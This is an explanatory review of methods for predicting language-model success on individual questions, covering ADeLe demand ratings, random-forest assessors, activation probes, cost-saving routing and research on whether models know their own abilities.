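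*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou and a team from Cambridge, Microsoft, Princeton and other institutions, tests this idea. It came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. The team calls its collection of rated questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", and the name is now also used for the whole method.

### Rating a question

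The researchers wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life.

The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume is how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. Ten easy additions marked as a single question need no more arithmetical skill than one, but a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only 60% of the time.

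Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers set these levels by judgement, with some help from education statistics, and did not test people on the questions.

GPT-4o rated one question against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a random guess or an obvious shortcut will fail. For a question with four options, it is 75.

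The finished collection has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings. The researchers started with 21,996 questions and dropped over a quarter of them, mostly because GPT-4o judged the question or its answer key to be faulty, or because two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This made the labels cleaner, but users will still send ambiguous questions, so an operator's predictions will probably be somewhat less accurate than the published ones.

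### From the question to a prediction

In one question from the collection, Miranda enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long in proportion until it is 10 cm wide. The task is to choose the new length from ten options. The highest rating GPT-4o gave the question was 2, for knowledge of the formal sciences, which include mathematics. The human raters also gave it a 2. A random guess fails 90% of the time, so the unguessability is 90.

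The assessor receives only the 19 numbers and never the text. It is a random forest, and each subject model has its own, trained on that model's right and wrong answers. Suppose that the trees group the Miranda question with training questions that the subject model answered correctly 94% of the time on average. The assessor then predicts a 94% chance of success. (The 94% is invented, but GPT-4o did get this question right.)

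The ratings describe only the question, so the researchers could reuse them for every subject model. Training and testing one forest took about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 160 seconds for a forest that used averaged GloVe vectors and 300 hours on a graphics processor for a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B.

These times leave out the rating, which is the expensive part of applying the method to new questions. Each question needs 18 ratings, and for each rating GPT-4o processes a long rubric and writes out its reasoning. If the subject model's answer is short, this could easily cost more than running the subject model. The method makes more sense when running the subject model is expensive or risky, or when someone wants to know in advance what kinds of question a model can handle.

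### Ability profiles

The researchers also used the ratings to describe the models themselves. To measure a model's knowledge of the natural sciences, they selected the questions that rated at least as high on that rubric as on any other. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level, assuming that success falls to zero by a hypothetical level 20. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

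For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 questions met this condition. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability score was 4.3. So it has about an even chance of correctly answering a question at level 4.3, and a better chance on easier ones.

A question about a 58-year-old man shows the reason for this restriction. GPT-4o rated it 2 for identifying relevant information but 5 for knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine. If a model fails the question, lack of knowledge is the likelier reason, so the question counts towards the applied-science curve at level 5 but not towards the curve for identifying relevant information.

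This kind of ability depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Adding hundreds of copies of each level 5 question would lower Llama's accuracy to below 40%, but it wouldn't change Llama's success rate at each level or its ability. The calculation also uses only one model's results, whereas item response theory usually estimates abilities from many models' responses.

Repeating this for all 18 rubrics gives an ability profile. In the profiles of the 15 subject models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantitative reasoning, and working out what people believe, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

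Profiles can help explain results that seem to conflict. In an example from the supplement, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy half of the OlymMATH mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on the hard half. The hard half has more questions at level 4 for reasoning, which is close to this model's ability. The curve of success against demand is steepest there, so a modest rise in demand causes a large drop in success. Explaining a known result is a weaker test of the profiles than predicting a new one, though.

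The assessor doesn't use the profile at all. It learns directly from the ratings and the outcomes. The researchers did also try predicting from the profile alone, with the formula

S = [(Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

where aᵢ is the model's ability on rubric i, dᵢ is the question's rating, g is the chance of guessing correctly, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns each difference into a probability. The formula is a kind of average, and r controls how much the low values pull it down. The best AUROC, at r = 0.25, was 0.757, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.106. The random forest did much better on both, at 0.838 and about 0.01.

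Averaging is probably part of the problem. If a question has ten options and the model's ability is two levels above the demand on every rubric, the formula gives 0.81. If one ability is instead two levels below the demand, the formula still gives 0.74, even though lacking one essential ability can be enough to fail. A random forest can learn that a single high demand often means failure.

### How well the assessor predicted

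The 15 subject models were six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Their accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, the test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the second, they held out whole tasks, so an assessor might have to predict results on MMLU-Pro's law questions after training on the benchmark's other subjects. In the third, they held out whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, followed by the ECE. The averages give more weight to more accurate subject models.

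| Test questions | Demand ratings | GloVe vectors | Fine-tuned LLaMA | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.838 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.729 / 0.001 |
| New tasks | 0.811 / 0.024 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.704 / 0.043 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.038 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 | 0.699 / 0.090 |

(The figures for GloVe, LLaMA and the ECE of 0.011 come from the preprint, and the rest from the *Nature* version. The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, and the table corrects for this.)

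On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did. They ranked questions better on new material, and their advantage grew as the material became less familiar.

The GloVe assessor did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. The test design may explain part of this. Leaving an easy benchmark out of training lowers the success rate in the remaining records, so an assessor that learned nothing useful will predict low success on the easy questions. The reverse happens with a hard benchmark. If the researchers pooled the predictions for all the held-out benchmarks, this would lower every assessor's AUROC, including that of the assessor based on demand ratings.

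The last column is the most informative comparison. To get these predictions, the researchers simply asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5, and trained a forest on that one number. On new benchmarks it ranked questions about as well as the fine-tuned LLaMA, and its AUROC was only 0.05 below that of all 19 numbers. For the two largest DeepSeek models, it did as well as the full set. So a good part of what ADeLe predicts on unfamiliar benchmarks seems to be general difficulty, and the detailed ratings add a moderate amount to that. They help more with calibration, where the error fell from 0.090 to 0.038. (The near-perfect 0.001 on familiar tasks mostly shows how easily a crude predictor can get a good ECE.)

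Averages also hide a difference between kinds of model. Moving from familiar tasks to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to a shortage of varied and very hard questions. The best models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, so the ratings could not separate their successes from their failures well. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so this problem will be worse for newer ones.

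Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method's accuracy on new tasks is about 88% for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. On new tasks, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for the Llama model.

### Which ratings matter

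The previous section raised the concern that an assessor might depend more on a question's format than on its content. The three ratings related to format (atypicality, volume and unguessability) were fairly predictive by themselves on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.742, but less so on new benchmarks, where they reached only 0.644. The other 16 ratings alone reached 0.731 on new benchmarks, close to the full set's 0.747, so the assessor's performance there depends little on the format ratings.

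Six of the 19 numbers predicted success nearly as well as the full set, with an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks. The six were unguessability and the ratings for formal-science knowledge, logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information, and knowing what one does and doesn't know. Using only these would reduce the rating work, but the most useful ratings differed between model families, and some of the dropped ones may have looked unimportant only because few of the benchmarks involve those demands.

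The researchers also tried two existing taxonomies in place of their own. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts questions by goals such as remembering, applying and evaluating. Miller and Tang's taxonomy sorts requests to language models into types such as summarisation and technical assistance. Predictions based on each had an AUROC of 0.659 on familiar tasks, well below that of the single difficulty rating. So the choice of rubrics matters, although neither taxonomy was designed for predicting success.

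### Do people and other models agree with the ratings?

Five of the paper's authors checked 900 of GPT-4o's ratings, 50 for each rubric. Three of them rated each case independently, and the group then settled large disagreements by discussion and small ones by majority vote. They measured agreement with r_WG, which is 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they differ as much as random ratings would. Agreement among the humans averaged 0.83 before discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied-science knowledge, at 0.75.

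These are good scores, but the index is fairly lenient. On a six-level scale, two ratings one level apart score about 0.83. Some individual disagreements were large. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters settled on level 0 for applied-science knowledge, while GPT-4o chose level 4. The human raters also co-wrote the paper, so people who had only the written rubrics might agree less.

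The predictions don't depend much on using GPT-4o to rate the tasks. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3, another large model, the average AUROC was almost the same, at 0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks. Shuffling the order of the options in 200 multiple-choice questions also changed GPT-4o's ratings very little.

GPT-4o was both a rater and a subject model, which could have made it look unusually predictable. But it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, and its disagreements with the human raters had almost no overall correlation with its wrong answers.

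### Can a weaker model rate questions for a stronger one?

GPT-4o rated the demands of questions that o1 answers better than it does. As models improve, raters will keep being used on questions that newer models answer better than they do. A rater that can't solve a problem may misjudge what the problem requires.

The supplement has some evidence that a much weaker rater makes the predictions worse but still useful. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, agreed less with the human raters (0.74). An assessor for o1 that used its ratings had an AUROC of 0.812 on familiar tasks and 0.676 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.853 and 0.710 with GPT-4o's ratings.

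It doesn't answer the question for problems at the limit of current ability, because the collection has so few of them. A rater may recognise that two research problems are very hard without being able to tell which one a leading model will solve. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics that would divide level 5+ into levels 5 to 10, which would require raters who can tell those levels apart.

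### Are the levels comparable?

The researchers intend level 4 to mean the same amount of demand on every rubric, which is a strong claim because nobody has checked the levels against people's success rates. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) follows the same rating method with its own 18 capabilities, but doesn't assume that a level 4 demand on working memory equals a level 4 demand on understanding other minds. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) keeps the ADeLe rubrics and tries to base the levels on people's success rates. It starts from questions that people have answered, uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer them correctly, and takes the logarithm of that share as the difficulty.

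This objection matters much more for the profiles than for the assessor. Choosing questions for a profile requires comparing ratings across rubrics, so if level 4 on one rubric is as demanding as level 3 on another, the wrong questions go into the curve. The assessor is a random forest, which only tests whether a rating is above or below some value on its own rubric, so stretching or shifting one of the scales would leave its predictions essentially unchanged.

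Other researchers have found further uses for the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to help measure models' propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. These uses suggest the ratings are convenient and informative, but do not test how well the assessor predicts.

### How much is left to predict?

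Better ratings can't remove all the error. The supplement lists sources of unpredictability including lucky guesses, memorised questions, models that answer partly at random, and small wording changes that alter an answer but not the ratings. Mistakes in grading and rating add more error. In a check of 100 graded answers, 98 had been graded correctly.

The researchers conclude that their results understate what the method could achieve with cleaner data. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much of the remaining error is irreducible. Repeated runs of each subject model on the same questions would show how much comes from randomness in its answers. Without such runs, we can't tell whether an AUROC of 0.747 on new benchmarks is close to the best achievable score or far below it.

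### Long tasks

All the collection's questions are text with a single checkable answer. The researchers excluded tasks that need long written passages or have several valid answers, and most subject models could write no more than 2,000 tokens. They acknowledge that few of the questions test interaction or adaptive decisions, and they encourage others to extend the rubrics. Microsoft also says the method can be extended to systems that use images or control robots.

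Extending ADeLe to software agents may take more than new rubrics. A rater can see most of what a mathematics problem demands by reading it, but a request to fix a bug may be one sentence long, and its difficulty depends on the code, the available tools and what the agent discovers along the way. The rater would need access to much of that material before the run. Long tasks also give an agent many chances to make and correct mistakes. The volume rating partly accounts for the chances to make them, since it rises with the time a person would need, but no rubric directly measures how easy errors are to notice and undo.

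## Outside predictors compared with a model's judgement of itself

The assessors described so far work from the question and past results. An operator could instead ask the subject model whether it expects to succeed, or look for signs of success in its activations. People can often tell whether they know a fact before they try to recall it, while an outsider would have to guess from what such people usually know. If language models have a similar ability, an assessor that uses only the question misses useful evidence.

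A model's activations contain information about whether it will succeed on a question. Researchers disagree about how much of that information is specific to the model and how much another model could work out from the question.

### Four sources of self-assessment

The simplest way to get a model's judgement of itself is to ask it for its chance of being right, say from 0 to 100, before or after it answers. This *stated confidence* is available from any model, including commercial ones whose internals are secret.

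*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes. An operator can read off the probability of the answer the model chose, or ask the model whether its answer is correct and read the probability of "yes". Either way, the model normally has to answer first. The GPT-3 estimates that slightly outperformed Zhou and colleagues' assessor were token probabilities.

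Developers can also train a model to predict its own success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to take a question and estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing one. They also tested whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than a different model does, and got mixed but generally positive results with models of about GPT-3's level. Binder, Chua and colleagues review this line of work in *Looking Inward* (2024) and report some evidence that models' predictions of their own knowledge carry over to new kinds of question.

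The fourth source is a probe. Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of activations for every token. A probe usually takes the list for the last token of the prompt, which reflects what the model has computed about the question so far.

Only a signal available before the answer can be compared directly with an assessor. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this timing for six fairly small models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Always guessing each model's more common outcome was right 63% of the time, averaged over the six. Predictions based on the model's stated confidence were right 66% of the time if the model gave it before answering and 69% if it gave it afterwards. A classifier that used the model's activations reached 74%, but it read them at the first token of the answer, when the model had begun to respond.

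### A simple probe, and where it fails

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They ran a model on thousands of trivia questions and saved its activations at the last token of each question. They then averaged the activations for the questions it went on to answer correctly (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction that points from failure towards success. A new question with activations h gets the score

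score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before right answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of the right answers. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. To get a probability, an operator would need to convert the score with a method such as Platt scaling.

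Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they asked the models how confident they were and trained an assessor on OpenAI's text embeddings of the same trivia questions. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Assessor | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
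| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on familiar questions for five of the six models, but the probe did better on most of the unfamiliar ones, sometimes by a wide margin. The models' stated confidence was usually a poor predictor, though Llama 3.3 70B's scored 0.91 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for its probe.

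The probe performed as well when trained on about 2,560 trivia questions as on the full 48,540, and 160 were enough to find a usable direction. Some models occasionally replied that they didn't know the answer, and the probe scored those questions lower than the ones the models answered incorrectly.

None of the methods worked on GSM8K, a set of short, multi-step word problems. The paper suggests that factual recall and arithmetic may involve different signals, but the number of steps seems a likelier cause, since the same probe did well on arithmetic questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" The models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, far below what most models of this size achieve when they write out their working, so they probably answered with little or none. An assessor or probe for a present-day model would have to predict the outcome of a long piece of reasoning.

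Some of these directions may also be narrower than they look. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the smaller datasets, such as Olympic medals, the resulting directions mostly had nothing in common. A probe trained on one kind of question may therefore have learned what makes that kind of question hard, rather than a general signal of success. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because trivia covers so many subjects.

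### Probes and long reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues did better on mathematics in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by training their probes on mathematics. One of the models they studied was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. They ran it five times on each problem and counted a success if its most common answer was correct.

They then fitted a separate logistic regression for every layer of the model and each of the last few prompt tokens. (These tokens are the same for every problem because they form a fixed marker of where the model's reply begins, but the activations at them depend on the whole prompt.) They kept the layer, token position and penalty on large weights that worked best on validation records, applied Platt scaling, and tested the chosen probe once. For the MATH benchmark, they used 6,000 problems for training,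 1,500 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

Here are the results on mathematics as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The last four columns give the AUROC of each predictor.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Word counts | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

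The linear probe beat word counts at every setting, but its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model became more accurate. Its margin over word counts could be larger with smaller models that answered once. A probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 0.84, compared with 0.64 for word counts. For a general-purpose model of the same size, the probe reached 0.68, lower than the 0.73 for prompt length alone.

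Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning changes how the activations represent success, so that a weighted sum of them can no longer detect it. Their evidence is that the non-linear probe, a small neural network, recovered much of the lost performance at the high reasoning setting.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The non-linear probe did slightly worse than the linear one at the medium setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on a set of competition problems to predict the share of runs that would succeed. Between the low and high settings, the non-linear probe's rank correlation with the actual share fell from 0.44 to 0.11, while the linear probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

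The mathematics results also combine three test sets, one of which, AIME 2025, has just 30 problems. At the high setting, GPT-OSS-20B got 93.3% of these right, so it failed only two. If the three sets count equally, a third of the average depends on where a probe happened to rank those two problems.

Predictions from word counts don't use activations, yet their AUROC also fell, by 0.10 compared with 0.14 for the linear probe. So most of the decline probably has little to do with how the model represents success. A simpler explanation is that a model that reasons for longer solves most of the problems that look hard, and its remaining failures may come from slips partway through, which no predictor could detect from the question. The probe's advantage over word counts shrank from 0.10 to 0.06, which is not much.

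### Savings from routing with probes

Even imperfect probes can help an operator choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options for each problem: GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three settings, and two smaller models. Their rule weighed predicted success against cost.

On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting for about 70% less. On AIME 2025, it again matched the high setting, for $1.15 instead of $1.75, but that result could easily have been different because the test has only 30 problems. On GSM8K, it ended up using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 94.5% right for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 at the high setting.

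The GSM8K saving doesn't require predictions about individual problems, since an operator who tried each option on a few hundred problems would reach the same decision. The same may be true of part of the saving on MATH, where the medium setting was less than one percentage point behind the high one. Always using the medium setting would have saved money at almost no loss. The router did beat each option used alone at comparable cost, so the probes contributed something, but the 70% figure is relative to the most expensive option.

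### Can another model predict just as well?

If a model has special access to its own chances of success, it should predict them better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They use the term "correctness model" for any system that estimates the probability that a model's answer is right. Some of their correctness models read the answer, which makes them verifiers, while others get only the question and the name of the subject model, which, as they point out, makes them assessors.

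They built the question-only version by fine-tuning a large language model on about 10,000 records from MMLU. Each record contained a question and a yes-or-no query about whether a named subject model would answer it correctly. They used the fine-tuned model's probability of "yes" as the prediction. The subject models had written out their answers in full, and another model had graded them.

Llama3-70B's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same records of Llama's results, predicted them correctly 78.2% of the time. This suggests that Llama had no advantage, but accuracy is a weak test here because Llama scores 78.3% on MMLU, so a predictor that always predicted success would have been right about as often.

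The AUROCs are more informative:

| Subject model | AUROC predicting itself | AUROC of another model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (second experiment) | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

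Self-prediction won three times out of six. Some of these differences only show that one model is a better predictor in general. Qwen3-8B, for instance, predicted both itself and Qwen2.5-7B better than Qwen2.5-7B did. For two models A and B, one can cancel this out by comparing the two self-predictions with the two cross-predictions:

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A + B on B) − (A on B + B on A)]

This gives an AUROC advantage of about 0.013 for the two largest models and 0.009 and 0.005 for the other two pairs. Each AUROC comes from about 3,500 test questions and has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the true advantage on MMLU is very small and could be zero.

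### Learning from many models' records

Since a model seems to have so little advantage in predicting its own success, a developer can train one predictor on the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They call this predictor a generalized correctness model, and its question-only form is a generic assessor.

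The question-only version was about two percentage points more accurate than assessors trained on one subject model each. Each of those assessors had as many records of its own subject model as the question-only version had, so the improvement came from the records of the other seven models. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the rest, so each model's results help predict the others'.

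Some of the paper's predictors are also given the answer. A predictor that is good at the subject can then compare that answer with its own. When Qwen2.5-72B was given Llama3-70B's answers, its AUROC for predicting whether they were correct rose from 0.753 to 0.875. Llama reached only 0.788 when given its own answers, presumably because it could answer fewer of the questions correctly than Qwen.

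This version of the generalized model also transferred well to a subject model outside its training data. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own records. It transferred less well to new questions. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (both had an AUROC of about 0.90), but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor.

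Xiao and colleagues solved most of this problem by recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA records, which reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and made the accuracy equal to that of the TriviaQA predictor. In a separate test of rejection with a 5% error limit, they report 30% more coverage than with Llama3-70B's own token probabilities. All these figures come from predictors that read the answer, so they don't show how well the question-only assessor would transfer.

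### Asking twenty models at once

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for self-knowledge in what models say. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what it could infer from how hard the question is for models in general. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say, yes or no, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks.

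Moran and Whiting's main test compares two models at a time. Suppose model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't. If both have some self-knowledge, A should be more likely than usual to succeed where B fails. For each pair, they measured how closely the difference in confidence followed the difference in success across all the questions, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement in order and 0 for no relationship.

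The average τ was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on the MATH benchmark. These values are tiny, and they can arise without self-knowledge. If B fails every question and always predicts that it will fail, the differences between the models depend only on A, so a general sense of which questions are hard can produce a positive τ. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

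Moran and Whiting found another cause on MATH, where models trained to reason at length often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. The relationship was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median τ was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary ones. Moran and Whiting argue that a model has not shown self-knowledge if it works out the answer and then reports that it can find it.

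If a model has to solve a problem to predict whether it can, the prediction no longer saves a run. That matters to an operator, who might not care whether the prediction counts as self-knowledge. Any comparison between an assessor and a reasoning model's stated confidence is open to this objection unless it counts the tokens the model used to reach its estimate.

A yes-or-no reply is a crude measure, because a model that would put its chances at 60% on one question and 95% on another may say yes to both. Moran and Whiting therefore also asked one model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) the same question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. They compared this with the average reply of all the models and with a very basic assessor, a classifier that used surface features of the question, such as its length and number of digits. The table shows the AUROC for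 each.

| Benchmark | Subject model | Own replies | All models' replies | Question features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Scientific coding | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
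| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The models' own replies were clearly better predictors than the question features on general knowledge, where the surface of a question shows little about whether a model has learned the fact. On the first three benchmarks, the question features did at least as well. The average of all the models' replies was at least as good as the subject model's own replies in every row. This doesn't quite rule out self-knowledge. Averaging 20 replies cancels out individual errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had a little private information.

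One test in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) avoids that problem. The paper studies how often a model does something under given conditions, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, rather than whether it succeeds on a single question. After models saw the exact test items, their predictions of their own rates had an average correlation of 0.27 with the actual rates. The same predictions correlated almost as well with other models' rates, at 0.25. Asking a model about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself.

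One of their nine evaluations measured accuracy by school or university subject. They estimate that only about 4% of the predictable variation in this evaluation was specific to one model, since the models mostly scored lower in the same subjects. So even a model with perfect self-knowledge could have added little to predictions based on other models' results. Models may differ more on individual questions, since two models with the same chemistry score can miss different ones.

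### Evidence that models can predict themselves

The best evidence on the other side comes from Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour to predict simple properties of its replies, such as the second letter or whether the reply would be an even number. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new tasks.

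Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. On average, each model's accuracy about itself was almost 15 percentage points higher than the other model's accuracy about it, which is much too large a difference to be chance. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

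In a second experiment, GPT-4o was trained on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. The training included no examples of self-prediction. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this kind of evidence because the two models differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, and these differences could make a model better at predicting itself without any introspection. For example, a model that tends to continue a list of animals with "cat" may also lean towards "cat" when asked what some system would say.

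Even if Binder and colleagues are right about introspection, their result may not extend to predicting success. They suggest that a model predicts its own reply by simulating it internally, one step ahead. That would explain why their models failed on properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. Such simulation would also be little help in judging correctness, because a model can simulate that it would answer "1962" without having any way to check whether 1962 is right. When Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict that they would change their answers under pressure, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%.

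Another possibility is that models have useful information about their chances but confidence is the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate each of their attempts on several scales from 1 to 10, including effort, ability and confidence. For most models, low effort ratings predicted success better than high confidence ratings, especially on reasoning tasks. On factual recall, ability and confidence were more often the best predictors. The best scale for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average, though choosing the best of seven scales after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

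The effort ratings also have two properties we would expect from self-knowledge. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still helped predict success after the researchers controlled for an outside rating of difficulty. But the models gave these ratings after answering, so they could draw on their own attempts. This makes the ratings more like a verifier's judgement of an answer than an assessor's prediction.

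In a smaller experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues told six models to reflect on one or more of the scales before each hard question and allowed them to decline it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after reflecting on confidence, 39.4% after effort, and 41.5% after confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with effort than with confidence. So asking about effort can help before an answer too, but not reliably.

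### Self-knowledge, or a good reading of the question?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether it will succeed, but not what kind of information. A probe can predict failure on a twelve-digit multiplication because the activations reflect how long the numbers are, as nearly any other capable model's would. But if the activations also reflect how much the model has learned about an obscure wrestler, that information could differ between models and would be unavailable to an assessor that used only the text.

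Some results on competition problems suggest that much of a probe's accuracy comes from information about the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues had data on how hard students found each problem. Probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations predicted this difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.58. The comparison is a little unfair, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Still, the activations clearly contain a lot of information about difficulty that isn't specific to the model. But the probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' results did, so they had also picked up something besides human difficulty.

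Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read their results as evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe transferred to new subjects better than the assessor with text embeddings. But the probe had two advantages that their comparison doesn't separate. Its activations came from the subject model itself, and they came from a large model that can answer questions. The assessor used text embeddings, which can miss differences in difficulty. The probe might have transferred just as well with another large model's activations.

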